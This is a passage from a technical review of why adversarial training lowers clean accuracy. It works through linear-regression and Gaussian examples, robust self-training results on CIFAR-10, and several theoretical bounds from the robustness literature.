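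The theory explains why ordinary networks are fragile, but not why robust ones are less accurate. In Li and Li's problem, every image contains a robust pattern that identifies its class, so adversarial training also reaches almost perfect accuracy on clean images. Accuracy falls only if the robust pattern is missing or misleading in some images, as in the 5% of examples where $x_1$ has the wrong sign.

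## Linear models in which the cost can be calculated

Adversarial training might reduce accuracy by making it harder for a network to learn robust patterns from a limited number of examples, even if every photograph contains a robust pattern that identifies its class. This loss would disappear with enough data. In the weak-feature problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the loss would remain with any amount of data, because no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that problem. Nobody can train a network on unlimited photographs to see which kind of loss occurs, but the effect of unlimited data can be calculated for linear models, which base their answer on a weighted sum of the input values.

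### Perfect on the training images, worse on new ones

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) compared accuracy on the training and test images of CIFAR-10. Ordinary and adversarial training both gave 100% clean accuracy on the training images, and adversarial training also gave 100% robust accuracy. On the test images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and gave only 45.8% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy appeared on new images, as it did with Yang and colleagues' network.

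Raghunathan and colleagues then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of various sizes. The gap in clean error between standard and adversarial training was large for small training sets and shrank as the sets grew. Extrapolating from this, they expect more data to close the gap. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, in which adversarial training helped with few examples and hurt with many. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to their own choice of initial weights, which made training work better. With those weights, adversarial training had the lower clean error until both methods converged to the same small value.

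The gap might also widen at first and narrow later, which would make both trends possible. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) mentions a proof by Min and colleagues that this happens in a simple problem when the attack is weak. If the attack is strong enough to change the true answer, the gap in that problem never closes.

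### Correct labels that make a fit worse

The 2019 paper shows that perturbed examples can do harm even if all their labels are correct. Its example is a regression problem with squared-error loss, in which the model predicts a number. The true answer for an input x is x rounded to the nearest whole number, so a graph of the true function looks like a staircase. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The attacker may move a whole number by ε, which never changes the true answer, so the staircase is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

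Suppose a model is fitted to two training examples, x = 0 and x = 1, with labels 0 and 1. The model is the curve through them that bends least, measured by its squared second derivative. This is the straight line y = x, which is correct at every whole number. Adding copies of both examples moved by 0.25 in each direction, with their labels unchanged and still correct, forces the curve to stay near 0 around the first example, climb steeply, and stay near 1 around the second. Beyond the last copy, the curve's slope is only 0.13, so at x = 10 it predicts about 2.2 instead of the correct 10.

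In simulations with 40 examples, the robust fit was shaped like a staircase and did badly on new inputs. With 25,000 examples, the training set included every whole number that could occur, and the robust fit had a lower error than the standard one. The training loss is convex, so a failure to find its minimum can't explain the effect. Adding randomly perturbed copies instead of worst-case ones caused a similar increase in error with small training sets.

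If the true function is flat, a robust fit can be just as simple as a standard one. Adversarial training then lowers the error at every sample size, because the perturbed examples make the fit less sensitive to noise in the labels. Whether perturbed examples help or hurt therefore depends on how complicated a function must be to fit them. This could explain why adversarial training hurts clean accuracy much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

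### The minimum-norm fit

The 2020 paper generalizes the staircase example to linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, as in a large neural network. The minimum-norm fit is the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

Suppose an input has three values and the true answer is $x_1 + x_3$, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The minimum-norm fit is (0, 0, 1), which misses the effect of $x_1$. Adding the perturbation (1, 1, −1) to the example gives (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is still 1. To fit both examples, the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ must add up to 1, and the minimum-norm fit splits this equally, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1).

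The new fit is closer to the truth on $x_1$ but wrong on $x_2$, which the old fit had right. If the input values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on clean inputs falls from 1 to 0.5. But if $x_2$ has variance 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, because the mistake on $x_2$ contributes ten times as much to the error.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general formula for the change. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, v the part of the true weights that the perturbed examples add to the fit, and w the part that is still missing afterwards. The reduction in clean error is

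$$L_{\text{standard}} - L_{\text{augmented}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of the new information. The second can be negative, because learning about one combination of inputs can move the weights in the wrong direction for another. In the example with a variance of 10, v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75.

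The error can't rise if all input values are uncorrelated and have the same variance, because the fit then minimizes the same measure of size that determines the error. It also can't rise if the training and perturbed examples together cover every direction, because w is then zero, so more data can eliminate the increase in error.

The theorem assumes that the labels have no noise, the true function is linear, and no perturbation changes the true answer. It shows that a shortage of data is enough to cause a tradeoff, but not that it causes the one in image networks, where it is much harder to describe which perfect fit the network learns.

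### Robust self-training

Robust self-training (RST) uses unlabeled data to help choose among models that fit the labeled data perfectly. It first trains an ordinary model on the labeled examples and uses that model's predictions as labels for a larger, unlabeled set. It then trains a second model on both sets, using clean and adversarial losses.

In the three-value example, RST considers only weights that fit the labeled example and give the same answer before and after the perturbation. Of these, it picks the weights whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to those of the standard fit. When $x_2$ has a variance of 10, a weight on $x_2$ changes those predictions a great deal, so RST puts most of the weight on $x_1$. The resulting weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and their clean error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard fit and 2.75 for the minimum-norm fit to both examples.

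Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabeled inputs, RST never has a higher clean error than the standard fit. Its robust error also equals its clean error, so the tradeoff disappears. They then test RST on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images from the internet, a WideResNet-28-10, ε = 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
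|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency penalty only | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| RST with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

RST improved both measures, but its clean accuracy was still below that of ordinary training, so the guarantee from linear regression did not hold. With the same unlabeled images, ordinary self-training was 4.6 points more accurate than RST with adversarial training. The gap was 7.9 points without the extra images, so they closed less than half of it. The method that only penalized changes in prediction on the unlabeled images had lower clean accuracy than TRADES, so the copied predictions seem important to RST.

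Another experiment used an attack that rotates an image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to about 10% of its width. Training on the worst of ten such changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and RST raised it further, to 95.8%. These changes produce natural-looking images, so training on them doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

Researchers now use far more data. The RobustBench leader of April 2026, trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 4 points more clean accuracy than RST with TRADES had in 2020, and over 10 points more robust accuracy even under stronger attacks. Its clean accuracy is still about 2 points below Bunzel's reference figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 trained without such extra data. Because the networks also differ, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the original gap the synthetic images closed.

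### A Gaussian problem with unlimited data

With unlimited data, the best classifiers can be calculated directly from the distribution. Suppose two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common. Each input has 26 values, drawn independently from Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means yμ. The vector μ has one strong entry of 2 and 25 weak entries of 0.4. The attacker may change each value by up to ε = 0.4.

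A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Its two accuracies are

$$\text{clean} = \Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu - \epsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

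The Bayes-optimal classifier uses w = μ. Its weighted sum has an average of 4 + 25 × 0.16 = 8 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.83, so its clean accuracy is 99.8%. The attacker can reduce the sum by 0.4 × (2 + 25 × 0.4) = 4.8, which lowers the average to 3.2 and gives a robust accuracy of 87.1%.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best robust linear classifier moves each entry of μ toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. Here the entries become 1.6 and 0, so the classifier ignores all 25 weak values. Its clean accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.6) = 94.5%.

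Nonlinear classifiers can't do better under attack. If the attacker always moves every value by 0.4 toward the wrong class, the weak values average zero in both classes and contain no information about the label, while the strong value averages 1.6 in one class and −1.6 in the other. Even a classifier designed for these shifted inputs can be right at most 94.5% of the time, and only if it ignores the weak values. Any classifier with the best possible robustness therefore loses the 2 points of clean accuracy, however much data is available.

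Giving up a little robustness recovers most of that accuracy, as the next table shows. The strong value has a weight of 1, and all weak values share another weight.

| Weight on each weak value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| 0.2 (Bayes-optimal) | 99.8% | 87.1% |

Giving each weak value a weight of 0.05 raises clean accuracy by 1.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by only half a point. The weak values average zero under attack, so a small weight on them adds only a little noise, while on clean inputs it adds useful evidence. In this problem, training only for the highest robust accuracy loses more clean accuracy than necessary.

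### When the attack has a limited Euclidean length

The cost disappears in this problem if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The attacker can then reduce the weighted sum by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, so robust accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\|w\|_2} - \epsilon\right).$$

The attack subtracts the same ε regardless of the weights. The weights with the highest clean accuracy therefore also have the highest robust accuracy. With ε = 1, the Bayes-optimal classifier has 99.8% clean and 96.6% robust accuracy. Ignoring the weak values would lower clean accuracy to 97.7% and robust accuracy to 84.1%.

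An attack on every value at once instead subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Spreading the weight over many values increases $\|w\|_1$ much more than $\|w\|_2$, so the attack does the most damage to classifiers that combine many weak pieces of evidence.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that for two Gaussian classes and a Euclidean attack, a linear classifier is the best robust classifier of any kind. If a share π of the inputs belongs to class +1, it predicts +1 when

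$$x^\top\mu\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\right) > \frac12\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

When the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero, so ε has no effect on the decision. The proof assumes that both classes have the same variance in every direction and that ε is smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$.

If one class is rarer, the attack moves the best boundary toward that class. One of the paper's examples has a mean of length 1, an attack of length 0.5, and a positive class that makes up 20% of the inputs. The formula gives the following accuracies.

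| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rare-class inputs classified correctly, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Most robust | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

The overall loss is 2.5 points, but the loss for the rare class is much larger. Always predicting the common class would give 80% on both measures, only slightly below what the most robust classifier achieves under attack.

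Adding a third class can create a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy even if all classes are equally common. Suppose three classes lie on a line, with means −2, 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.5. The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns inputs between −1 and 1 to the middle class, and it has about 79% clean and 59% robust accuracy. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has about 65% clean and 62% robust accuracy. The middle class is hard to defend because the attacker can push an input across either of its two boundaries.

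Dobriban and colleagues prove that this is the best robust classifier among those that divide the line into at most three intervals, one for each class. They conjecture that no other classifier does better. A small change in the frequency of the middle class can make the best robust classifier suddenly stop predicting that class. Unequal class sizes can't explain the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class, but competition among its ten classes might.

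### Features with different amounts of spread

The Euclidean result also depends on all input values having the same variance. For example, suppose there are two equally common classes and only two input values. The first value has mean 2y and standard deviation 1. The second value has mean 0.4y and standard deviation 0.2, like the average of the 25 weak values in the earlier example. The Bayes-optimal classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 10 and a clean accuracy of 99.8%.

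An attack of Euclidean length 0.4 can exploit the large weight on the second value, so robust accuracy is only 91.7%. The best robust classifier divides each mean by its variance plus a constant τ, which grows with the attack's length. Here τ is about 0.14, so the weights become 1.75 and 2.19. This lowers clean accuracy to 99.2% and raises robust accuracy to 96.4%.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, from October 2026, uses this formula to determine exactly when the loss of clean accuracy remains. Let r be the number of different variances among the independent directions in which the class means differ. If r = 1, adding τ changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction, so the classifier keeps its full clean accuracy. If r is 2 or more, the direction changes, and the clean error stays above its minimum even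 with unlimited data.

The paper proves this for a simplified linear form of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network trains on many classification tasks. For a new task, it reads some labeled clean examples along with the input to be classified, and its weights don't change. If the network is deep enough, adversarial training across tasks leads it to the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks. The proof assumes that all tasks are rotated versions of one Gaussian problem.

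In the same model, when the number of input values d is large and the attack almost cancels the class means, one labeled example is enough to get close to the best possible clean accuracy. But getting equally close to the best robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to √d.

The paper's experiments on real images used six-layer transformers without the linear simplification. On two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. These experiments used limited data, so they don't test whether the loss of clean accuracy is permanent.

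*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for linear classifiers that learn from examples. In its model, the label depends on a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, possibly with noise. The numbers of examples and input values both grow without limit, with α examples per input value. If all features have the same variance, importance and exposure to attack, the clean and robust errors of adversarial training differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant divided by α, so adversarial training makes little difference when α is large.

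With two types of feature, one easier to attack than the other, the difference doesn't vanish. Stronger protection of the easily attacked features during training raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The tradeoff comes from features that are both useful for predicting the label and vulnerable to attack. If the attack mainly affects features that have little to do with the label, strong enough adversarial training can remove the boundary error without reducing accuracy.

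### Results for other distributions

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a bound that doesn't require Gaussian data. For classification, the clean error plus the robust error is at least the share of inputs whose predicted class can change under a perturbation of size at most ε, because two different predictions can't both match the same label.

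If every nearly optimal classifier changes its prediction close to many inputs, the bound implies that robustness reduces accuracy. However, for classification errors the bound adds little to the earlier split into natural and boundary error, which already implies that the robust error alone is at least as large as the share of inputs near which the prediction changes.

The result is more useful for other losses, such as the squared error. Bahmani applies it to models that raise a weighted sum to a fixed power and finds a limit on ε beyond which robustness requires giving up some accuracy. This limit suggests that models with higher powers, which are steeper, are harder to defend.

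A permanent loss of clean accuracy can be too small to notice. The bound by Morris and colleagues implies a loss of order at most ε² near a smooth boundary, and the Gaussian problem with 25 weak values follows this pattern. The most robust classifier loses 2.0 points of clean accuracy at ε = 0.4, about 0.09 points at ε = 0.2, and about 0.015 points at ε = 0.1.

The theorem covers any norm and limits how far the boundary moves to a constant times ε, but that constant can be large. In the smooth case, Morris and colleagues write it as the number of input values times a second constant. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so at ε = 8/255 the limit is about 96 times the second constant. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the theorem restricts the boundary's movement on these images only if the second constant is below about 0.01.

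### The assumption that decides whether the cost disappears

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the tradeoff can disappear only if a single classifier minimizes both clean and robust error. Raghunathan and colleagues guarantee that such a classifier exists by assuming that no allowed perturbation changes the true label. In the Gaussian problems, the classes overlap, so a small perturbation near the boundary can change which class is more likely. One classifier can minimize both errors only in special cases, such as two equally common classes with equal variances and a Euclidean attack.

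Raghunathan and colleagues argue that human vision is an accurate and robust classifier for photographs, because people don't notice the perturbations. The small human-alignment study on CIFAR-10 makes this less certain, since people misidentified some of the attacked images.

The Gaussian results suggest that at least some loss of clean accuracy is permanent. Features of real images have very different variances, which Tanner and colleagues model with a power law. If photographs behaved like Gaussian classes, they would therefore fall under the case r ≥ 2, in which the clean error stays above its minimum.

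None of these models predicts how much of the roughly 8-point loss on CIFAR-10 is permanent. The training-set experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues address that question more directly, but they stop at the 50,000 images of the original training set. Extending them would require training the same network with and without adversarial examples on much larger sets. RobustBench does not provide this comparison, because it does not pair its models with ordinary networks trained on the same synthetic images.
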